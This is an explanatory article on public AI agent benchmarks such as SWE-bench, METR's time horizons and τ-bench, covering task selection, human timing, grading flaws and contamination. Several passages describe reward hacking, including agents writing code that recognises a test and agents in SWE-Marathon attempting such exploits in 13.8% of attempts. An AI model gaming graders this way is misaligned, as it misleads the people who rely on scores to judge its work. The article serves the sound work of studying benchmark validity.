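# Public benchmarks of AI agents and how they shape views of AI progress

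## What an agent benchmark is and who makes them

An agent benchmark is a standard test of how well AI agents carry out tasks such as repairing a piece of software or ordering something on a website. An *agent* here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a web browser. The benchmark's makers give the same tasks to many systems and publish how often each one succeeds. Researchers, companies and governments use the results to compare models, and people outside the field use them to judge how fast AI is advancing.

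Older benchmarks resemble written exams. *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer from the US policy programme Aspen Digital, describes the typical benchmark as a pair of datasets, one of prompts and one of expected answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions from many disciplines, works this way. The model answers each question, a person or program compares the answer with the key, and a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question. An agent, by contrast, takes actions such as editing files and filling in forms. Each step starts from the result of the last, so mistakes can spread and compound, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. What gets graded also changes. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state in which it left its surroundings. A flight-booking agent may report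 that the flight is booked, but the grade depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The same set of tasks can test a model with or without the tools of an agent. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real software problems from 12 public projects written in Python. In its first tests, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model read them and wrote a correction in a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 1.31% of the problems this way. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) then let the same model open files, run programs and revise its work, and the model solved 12.47%.

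### One task, from instruction to score

Yang and colleagues published the complete log of their agent's attempt at one of these problems, a bug in Requests, a Python library that other programs use to fetch web pages. A program requests a page by sending the server the word GET. If a program gave Requests that word as raw bytes instead of text, the library converted it with Python's own notation still attached, so the server received b'GET' and replied that it could not find the page. A user had reported the bug on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss bugs, and this report became the agent's instruction. Such reports average 195 words, while the code that comes with them averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The agent is not told which lines to change or shown the tests that will be used to judge its fix.

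A model on its own only produces text. A *scaffold*, such as SWE-agent, is the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it results and keeps it working. At each turn, SWE-agent prompts the model for a short piece of reasoning and one command, runs the command and returns the output, showing at most 100 lines of a file at a time. Yang and colleagues also supplied a worked demonstration from another task and a page of tips that they wrote after reading through earlier failures on practice problems. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for this kind of work to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test.

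The run took ten commands. The agent searched for `sessions.py`, which the bug report mentioned, and found two copies. It judged that the one in a build folder was probably a by-product and opened the other. The file had 671 lines, and the faulty line was not among the first hundred, so the agent searched for the function identified in the report as the cause. It jumped to line 428 and inserted three lines, one of them a comment, to turn raw bytes into ordinary text before the conversion. Then it wrote and ran a small script that sends a request in the form that had caused the bug. The server returned code 200, which means success. The agent deleted the script and submitted its change.

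The *grader* then decides whether the agent did the task. It can be a test, program, model or person. Some benchmarks use a second AI model with a written marking scheme, or human experts. SWE-bench uses the software project's own automatic tests. For every task, at least one test fails on the faulty code and passes once the code is correctly repaired. A median of 51 further tests per task check that whatever worked before still works. The change had to pass all of these tests for the task to count as solved, and it did.

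The tests give a blunt verdict. The human developers had repaired the same line with a helper function that Requests already contained, whereas the agent wrote its own equivalent. Yang and colleagues note that this could make the code harder to maintain, but the tests do not measure this. The agent's own trial with the script did not count towards the result either. A pass can also mislead because of reward hacking or contamination. *Reward hacking* is earning a passing grade without doing what the task intended, for instance by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The human repair of the Requests bug is public on GitHub, where anyone assembling training data can find it. Some newer benchmarks therefore withhold most of their material. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and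 colleagues, 2026), for example, released only 150 of its 1,490 tasks.

### From single runs to a published result

Many runs end worse. On a problem from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the same agent reproduced the bug, made several unhelpful searches and then scrolled through a very long file until it had spent its $4 budget, without submitting anything. A benchmark's headline score is the average of such verdicts over its *task suite*, the fixed set of tasks in the benchmark. Here the agent solved 286 of 2,294 tasks, which gives the 12.47% score.

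The score of 12.47% is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. A *confidence interval* is the range of values that the measurement leaves plausible. If we treat the tasks as a random draw from all bugs of the same kind, the usual 95% interval runs from about 11% to 14%. Yang and colleagues also tested the agent on a selection of 300 easier tasks, and it solved 54 of them, or 18%. The interval for that score is roughly 14% to 22%, so two agents whose scores differ by three points on a benchmark of that size may well be equally good.

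Chance also affects results because a model does not produce the same text on every run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 300 tasks six times, the average barely changed, but individual tasks could switch between success and failure. *Reliability* is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

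Benchmark makers deal with this by running each task several times, which takes a lot of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced agents, first tries a new model on a small practice set, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run every task in the main suite six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In principle that takes a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks turn out to need repair, and several people have to review the runs that look like reward hacking.

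A success rate also gives little indication of how hard the tasks were. To judge difficulty, researchers need a *human baseline*, the time people take or the success they have on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports how long skilled professionals needed for METR's tasks. One task, working out how to convert data from one format to another and writing a script for it, took 56 minutes. METR uses these times to calculate an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The *doubling time* is how long the best time horizon takes to double. One reason to prefer time horizons to percentages is *saturation*, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Unlike a percentage,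 which is capped at 100, a time horizon can keep growing as long as someone supplies longer tasks.

### The makers and what they want to know

Some of the best-known agent tests come from people who worry about what agents might do. METR, which is funded by donations, studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. This is why its task suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Its most recent capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research itself. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, also exists because of concern about catastrophic risk, but its main agent benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, measures how much freelance work agents can deliver to a standard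 a paying client would accept. The Center built the index with the company Scale AI.

Governments have similar worries but fewer ready-made tests. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, for the British government. Its most widely useful product is arguably Inspect, a free software package for building and running evaluations. Inspect includes the standard parts of a benchmark: a way to write down tasks, a scaffold, an isolated computer for the agent to work on, and graders.

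Other groups are motivated by something closer to scientific curiosity. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, wants to know how quickly the field is moving, which is the subject of its *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. ARC Prize, a foundation unrelated to the Alignment Research Center from which METR grew, wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places agents in small games whose rules they have to discover.

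University researchers tend to build benchmarks both to serve their field and to give it a goal to work towards. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built SWE-bench, and a filtered version, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard test of programming agents. Stanford researchers built Terminal-Bench with the Laude Institute. Its second version has 89 hand-made tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a set of tests and a sample solution that proves the task possible. Sun and colleagues at Berkeley argue that AI progresses fastest where the field has a good test to optimise for, and that law, finance and manufacturing have lacked one. To help fill that gap, they worked with more than 250 professionals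 to assemble tasks in 55 fields of work, mostly from projects the contributors had already completed in their jobs.

AI companies test models for several reasons. Anthropic's engineers use private test suites to check whether a new version of a product is worse than the old one. Kwa and colleagues observe that many leading developers have committed to measuring specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Good scores also help sell models, a use that Aspen Digital finds increasingly common. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on economically useful work. Experts compare a model's reports, spreadsheets and other documents with the work of professionals in dozens of occupations. Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to other AI developers, publishes SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems longer and harder than those in SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis, a commercial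 tester, serves buyers of AI models. It runs competing models through the same tests, combines the scores in its Intelligence Index and lists them beside each model's price and speed.

Nearly all agent benchmarks have appeared since 2023. *AgentBench* (2023), released that August and billed as the first systematic benchmark of language models as agents, tested 27 models in eight environments. WebArena, from the same summer, offered working copies of four kinds of website, and the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 10.59% of its tasks. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation project, later METR, then had just 12 tasks, ranging from looking up a piece of text to retraining a language model. A survey from that autumn, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), described agent testing as being in its infancy. SWE-bench came out in October 2023, and the paper on SWE-agent followed in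 May 2024. By March 2025 METR had a suite of 170 tasks, the longest of which took people many hours. The suites of 2026 are larger still or take even longer to complete. Agents' Last Exam, from June, requires agents to combine typed commands with mouse clicks in professional software. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), from July, an agent may work through hundreds of steps before it succeeds or runs out of time, and the grader awards partial credit for how far it got.

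## Choosing the tasks and timing people on them

The choice of tasks and the time each one takes a person determine much of a time horizon before any agent starts work. Kwa and colleagues described both in unusual detail for METR's March 2025 suite, and critics have since examined those details closely. The suite has 170 tasks, ranging from choices that take a person a second to programming jobs that take about 30 hours.

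More than half of the tasks, 97, come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program for a graphics chip so that it tests trading strategies 30 times faster. The tasks fall into 46 families of similar tasks. An agent that can build a small crossword can often build a bigger one, so Kwa and colleagues give each task in a large family less weight.

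RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) contributes seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each meant to take an expert eight hours. In one, the agent receives a language model with a scrambled internal table of words and has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task longer than a minute, so Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks to measure them, called SWAA (software atomic actions). Some are multiple-choice questions, such as which of four files probably contains a password or which team should look into an alert. Others ask for a missing word of code or a simple sum. To avoid biasing the results, the task writers produced 71 tasks without trying any model on them, then dropped five that more than one human tester failed. SWAA tasks need no tools or sequence of steps, so they are closer to exam questions than to agent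 work. The suite also has few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes.

### How a task gets into the suite

METR wrote some of its tasks and bought others. It offered outsiders $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task they submitted, under a bounty programme it has since paused. A proposal had to include the prompt for the agent, an outline of the steps, the likely sticking points, an estimate of the time and cost for a person, and a scoring method. METR wanted hard tasks first, because its staff could make easier versions by adding guidance or supplying part of the solution.

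An early call for submissions, METR's *Bounty*, asked for tasks that took more than two hours, and ideally some that took more than 20, and that were easy to check for bugs and loopholes. It also asked for tasks that suit the strengths of language-model agents. This preference carried over into HCAST, where every task can be solved by typing commands and few involve images. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) about the limits of time horizons, reports that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen. He also says that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Selecting tasks this way could bias the results in either direction, and nobody has measured by how much.

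Before admitting a task, METR checked that at least one person had completed it using the instructions given, but this did not catch every problem. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 of the old ones and revised another 53, bringing the suite to 228. The removals and revisions were generally made because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily pass by reward hacking. About 40% of the original suite therefore needed repair or removal within a year.

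Tasks also have to be kept private where possible, because leaked answers can inflate scores. METR has not published SWAA as a set. The RE-Bench problems are public, but METR compresses the solution files so that web scrapers will not pick them up, and asks developers not to train on them. Some HCAST tasks adapt problems whose solutions were already online. In an analysis of the assumptions behind time horizons, METR (2026) counted 34 of the 228 current tasks as having public instructions and solutions.

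All this is expensive, especially for long tasks. At the bounty's rate, a 20-hour task cost $6,000 before METR had timed anyone on it. David Rein, the METR researcher who managed the development of HCAST, said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that making tasks is harder and more expensive than timing people on them. Long tasks also require rarer expertise, and more of the people who try them fail. Thomas Kwa, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* by the pseudonymous task writer abstractapplic (2025), put METR's spending on timing alone at over $150,000. He wrote that his team had made "the fewest tasks we could to get acceptable error bars". He also acknowledged that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written many of the SWAA tasks.

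### What automatic scoring leaves out

A program scores every task in METR's suite. This makes grading cheap and consistent, but success has to be definable in code beforehand, which rules out most work that depends on taste or judgement. Kwa and colleagues list other ways their tasks are simpler than real ones. No task requires an agent to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few involve a resource that can run out. A single mistake rarely causes failure, partly because tasks that punish mistakes would have made human times more expensive to collect. The environment usually doesn't change unless the agent changes it.

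To find out how much this matters, two contractors and a METR researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. These include irreversible mistakes, an opponent that exploits errors, real-time coordination, an unfamiliar situation and having no way to check an answer before submitting it. Another factor is whether a solution can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, such as a small language model that reaches the required accuracy but takes a minute to produce each word. A task scores one point for each factor present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues think that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

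Agents did worse on messier HCAST tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. But agents seemed to improve about as much on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups from the start of 2023.

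This is only partly reassuring, because even the messier half of METR's suite is fairly clean. Rein told AXRP about a colleague who would not call any of the tasks messy, because each one comes with instructions for the agent and is scored by a program at the end. The ratings are also biased in the other direction. METR's staff picked factors they expected to cause problems for the models of the day, so the link between messiness and failure may be weaker for later models.

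A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues casts doubt on the idea of messiness. They took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the directions vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer wording led it to search more widely.

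### How benchmark tasks compare with jobs

METR concentrates on software partly because of the dangers it studies. Rein says it also does so because AI developers put much of their effort into this kind of work and because a program can check the results. Other benchmark makers also concentrate on software, though without METR's concern about danger. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that breaks jobs down into activities and skills. METR's suites were not among the 43.

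The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, sampled 10,288 tasks and used a language model to match each one to the relevant kinds of work and skills. On 90 examples that people also checked, the human and machine judgements agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers then compared the results with official figures for employment and pay.

Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but make up only 7.6% of US employment in their calculation. A summary of the study, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, counts 8,622 examples in this field against 3,186 in office and administrative support, which employs several times as many people. The most striking gaps are in jobs that people already do largely on computers:

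| Field of work | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They focus mostly on two, getting information and working with computers, which account for less than 5% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job. The benchmarks hardly cover dealing with other people, which almost every job involves.

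Together the 43 benchmarks covered 13 of O*NET's 23 broad job categories (56.5%) and 85.4% of the skills. These figures overstate coverage, because a category counts as covered if any sampled task touches it. OpenAI's GDPval had the widest reach, at 47.8% of job categories, while SWE-bench reached 13.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to convenience, since researchers build tests where they can easily write down the task and verify the answer. That seems right, and it fits METR's own account. A programming score can still be accurate despite the mismatch, but it provides very little evidence about office work in general.

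### Timing people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals from the fields the tasks cover. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin quotes further details from METR's paper on HCAST. METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for completing tasks quickly and successfully. For HCAST as a whole, 140 people made 563 attempts.

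On HCAST tasks, people worked in the same computing environment as the agents and tried to reach a set score, while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. On RE-Bench, METR instead gave people eight hours to do as well as they could, and set the pass mark for agents at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. They could use AI tools, which may have raised the mark. For SWAA, METR's own staff answered the questions in a web application built for the purpose, because the usual set-up adds seconds of delay, too much for a task that takes two seconds. Each question got three or four attempts.

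Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so between a third and a half did not count. Tasks with at least one success had between three and four on average. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human time and estimated it instead.

METR combines several people's times on a task by taking the geometric mean, which for three times is the cube root of their product. If three people finish a task in 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so the task counts as one hour long. The ordinary average would be 87 minutes, because the slowest person pulls it up. The geometric mean treats three times faster and three times slower as equal and opposite, which suits working times because a few people usually take far longer than the rest. It also predicted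 AI models' success better than the ordinary average, which would have made the task lengths about 25% higher.

If a fourth person gives up after four hours, the task still counts as one hour long. METR leaves out failures because many of them revealed little about the task. Some people had never used an essential tool, some got bored, and the pay scheme gave them a reason to drop a hard task for an easier one. But leaving failures out makes tasks look shorter than they are, because a person who fails after four hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in those times. They also calculated a time horizon for the human testers, as they do for models. It came to about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay for eight hours per task. They consider that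 figure artificially low because of the same problems with tools, boredom and pay.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a subtler problem with counting only successes. People who can solve a certain type of equation may take no longer to do it than most people take to multiply two numbers by hand, even though the equation is in an obvious sense harder. Rein replied that METR wants to remove expertise from the measure, because models can already answer questions that few people can but still struggle with errands. He hopes the time a competent person needs better measures how much sustained action a task requires, though he calls this an open area.

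### Whose hour is it?

Kwa and colleagues also compared their contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories, who knew the work. They timed the maintainers on issues from the repository, and contractors then attempted four of the same issues.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score (1 = usable as is) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
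| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

The maintainers were between 5 and 18 times faster than the contractors, who had to work out what unfamiliar tools were for, while the maintainers already knew where to look. Agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, the models almost always failed on issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer only five minutes. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and says its figures probably overstate the time an expert would take. The comparison covered only four jobs, which came from the sort of work in which knowing the code matters most. METR designed its HCAST tasks to need little background, so the gap there is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

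METR has measured few human times for its longest tasks. Its January 2026 suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The older suite had 14 such tasks, six of them with measured times.

abstractapplic describes how an estimate of this kind can come about. Nobody completed the contributor's HCAST task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor vouches for their honesty but dislikes the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

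Estimates can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, and the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

METR has since calculated that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. It also concludes that most of the longest tasks are probably rated too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues had suspected that the ratings were too short, because they counted only the people who succeeded. Both effects are real, and there are too few measured times to tell which is larger.

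### Witkin's critique

Witkin argues that, together, these weaknesses make it impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. He thinks the tasks are contrived, and that METR should have made performance on the messier half its main result, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. He criticizes the timing more harshly. METR generalized about "humans" from about three people per task. It found them through its own network, gave them work they had little background in, and paid them by the hour while timing them. He thinks the comparison with the maintainers makes it almost certain that the times are inflated.

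The complaint about the messier half is only partly fair. Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low scores come partly from length, which the time horizon already accounts for. Witkin also equates "messiest" with "most realistic", but even the messiest tasks in the suite have at most half of the messiness factors. His broader point is right, since METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than paid work.

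Hourly pay can reward slow work, but the bonuses weakened that incentive more than Witkin allows. By Witkin's account, anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. The fastest person got an additional bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. Suppose someone earns $80 an hour and tasks take two hours on average. Stretching one task to four hours earns $400, made up of $320 in wages and an $80 bonus. Finishing two tasks in the same four hours earns $480, even without being the fastest on either. Working slowly therefore earned more only when there was no further task to go on to. People attempted about four tasks each, which suggests that there often was one, though METR has not published enough about the assignments to confirm this. METR also reports an incentive to abandon hard tasks, which pushes recorded times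 down.

On sample size, Witkin expects that proper confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous, and says METR's recruitment method makes them impossible to calculate. METR's estimate of how much attempts vary partly addresses this concern. If single attempts usually fall within a factor of three, the geometric mean of three independent attempts should usually fall within a factor of two. That is a wide margin for any one task, but small compared with the suite's range, which runs from seconds to many hours. However, the calculation can't reveal an error that all the testers share. If everyone METR hired was slow because they lacked relevant background, averaging more of them would not help.

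Rein defends the recruiting by arguing that a random sample of the public would be useless, because most people never do this kind of work. This answers the objection that METR used skilled engineers, but not the objection that it found them through friends and colleagues. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. The remaining dispute is largely about wording. Witkin is right that "how long humans take" claims too much, and METR concedes most of this by advising readers to treat the times as a newcomer's. But that advice is in an FAQ, so readers who see only the graph will miss it.

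Readers who replied to the article in Transformer mostly accepted the individual faults but rejected the conclusion. One argued that the graph clearly contains some information, so the question is how much it should change people's views, and asked Witkin for testable predictions. Another thought the exact times hardly matter if growth is exponential. That defence holds only if timing errors don't change the doubling time. Witkin answered that the graph shouldn't change anyone's views, except to persuade them that AI is getting better at software engineering, which he thinks nobody doubts.

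The human times are unlikely to be mostly noise, because they predict which tasks models fail. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of -0.91 between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average success rate. The correlation between the models' own results was weaker, at 0.73. Much of the correlation with human time comes from comparing tasks that take seconds with tasks that take hours. The link is weaker within a narrower range, and Kwa acknowledged in his reply to abstractapplic that, among the 32 fully private HCAST tasks, it is hard to tell whether longer tasks are harder at all below an hour. Witkin's criticism is strongest for tasks of eight hours or more, because METR mostly estimated those times instead of measuring them. The best agents have since reached tasks of that length, and METR warns that this suite can't give reliable time horizons above 16 hours.

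## Automatic grading and leaked answers

Like METR, most benchmark makers use a program to grade each attempt, though a few pay people to judge the work. The score comes out too high if the program passes faulty or unfinished work, and too low if it fails sound work. Both errors can occur on the same benchmark and partly cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't prove that the individual grades are right.

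### How a program checks the work

Programming benchmarks mostly use unit tests. Each test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Unit tests are fast and reusable, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. KernelBench, in which agents write code for graphics chips, instead generates random inputs and compares the agent's results with a reference program's. Only the numbers in these inputs vary, not their shape or arrangement in memory, so code that fails on other shapes can still pass.

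For tasks such as changing a booking or editing a file, the grader usually compares the final state of the database or computer with one that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. The makers therefore have to anticipate every acceptable end state and check that the agent changed nothing else. Tasks that rely on live websites can also stop working when the sites change. After the release of OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a desktop computer, some of the sites it uses changed their layout, and 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks stopped working.

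When the task is to find information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. A grader that requires an exact match fails correct answers that are worded differently. One that looks for the stored answer anywhere in the reply accepts longer replies, but an agent can then pass by listing every possible answer. WebArena, the benchmark built on copies of websites, also has a language model judge some replies. One of its tasks asked how long a route would take. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but an agent that replied "45 + 8 minutes" passed, according to the article *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*.

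Agents can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the grader or the test environment. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on 20 very long programming tasks, reports that they tried this in 13.8% of attempts, though not always successfully. Benchmark makers now look for these weaknesses before release.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled a 43-item checklist based on faults like these. They drew on earlier reports of problems and on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards.

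The checklist centers on two kinds of validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts both violate this. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. A third part covers reporting, such as whether a benchmark's makers disclose known faults and the statistical uncertainty of their results.

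Some of the checks take little effort. Benchmark makers can run a sample solution to prove that a task is possible, or investigate any agent that fails the easy tasks and passes the hard ones. They can also test an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues did this on τ-bench, where the agent acts as a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checked only that the database was unchanged, so an agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

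This means that a τ-bench score below 38% on the airline tasks did not measure skill. Not every score was 38 points too high, though, since a competent agent would also pass the impossible tasks by refusing properly. The shop tasks were much less affected, because only 6% of them were impossible.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. The researchers also measured how far some of the faults could shift scores:

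| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a proper refusal | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Answer matching is too lenient | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Tests are poorly protected | Up to 100 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

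The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, are scores a useless agent could get, while the OSWorld figure comes from a real agent.

Smaller errors can still change a ranking. When researchers added stricter tests to SWE-bench, some repairs that had passed now failed. This changed the ranking of 24% of the agents on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection from the same source. The earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite had found wrongly accepted repairs on only 5.2% of Verified's problems and 7.7% of Lite's. The top agents' scores were so close that a few wrong verdicts were enough to reorder them.

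### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench often failed agents unfairly. It drew its problems automatically from GitHub bug reports and graded solutions with tests that the projects' developers had written to check their own fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether he was missing something. After a discussion that the agent never sees, the developers decided to warn users that the setting had no effect and would be removed, and the test requires the exact wording of that warning.

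OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers found serious faults in the descriptions of 38.3% of the problems and in the tests of 61.1%. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems, leaving about 540, and chose 500 of those for SWE-bench Verified.

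After the screening, GPT-4o's score with the best scaffold available rose from 16% on the original problems to 33.2% on the Verified ones. This is partly because Verified is easier. The reviewers expected 196 of its problems to take an engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 to take more than an hour. But agents also did better on Verified than on original problems of similar difficulty, most clearly on the easier ones, which suggests that many of the discarded problems had been unfair and not just hard.

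By August 2025 the best score was 74.9%, and six months later it had risen only to 80.9%. OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

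At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% the tests required details of one particular solution, in 18.8% they checked for things the description had not asked for, and 5.1% had other faults. One faulty test concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show the type of each value, such as text or a number, where the programmer had stated it. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests try to load even though the description never mentions it. An agent that solves the problem correctly but picks another name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

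In another case, from the algebra library SymPy, the developers fixed three bugs at once. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited problems, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose those 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are likely to be concentrated among such problems. The other 362 almost certainly don't have impossible tests, since o3 passed them consistently. Some may have tests that are too lenient, but auditing failures won't reveal those. Zhu and colleagues, who looked for ways to pass undeservedly, found mostly errors that raise scores, while OpenAI looked at failures and found errors that lower them.

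Even 16% is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that between 5% and 10% of Verified's problems were flawed. In 2024, three reviewers had checked each problem and missed these faults, perhaps because they had no record of a strong model's repeated failures to show them where to look.

If 82 problems are unfair, an agent that solved all the fair ones and none of the unfair ones would score about 84%. The best models already scored 81%, so they had little room to improve.

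### What the models remembered

Models were passing some of the flawed tests that should have held them back. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points of the total score. One of these problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new setting called `edit_only` that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. It had evidently learned this from Django's release notes or something similar.

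OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely. For each of the 500 problems, it used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the problem's description, the tests and the developers' fix, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A second model judged how much the answers revealed about the problem. Where they revealed a lot, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

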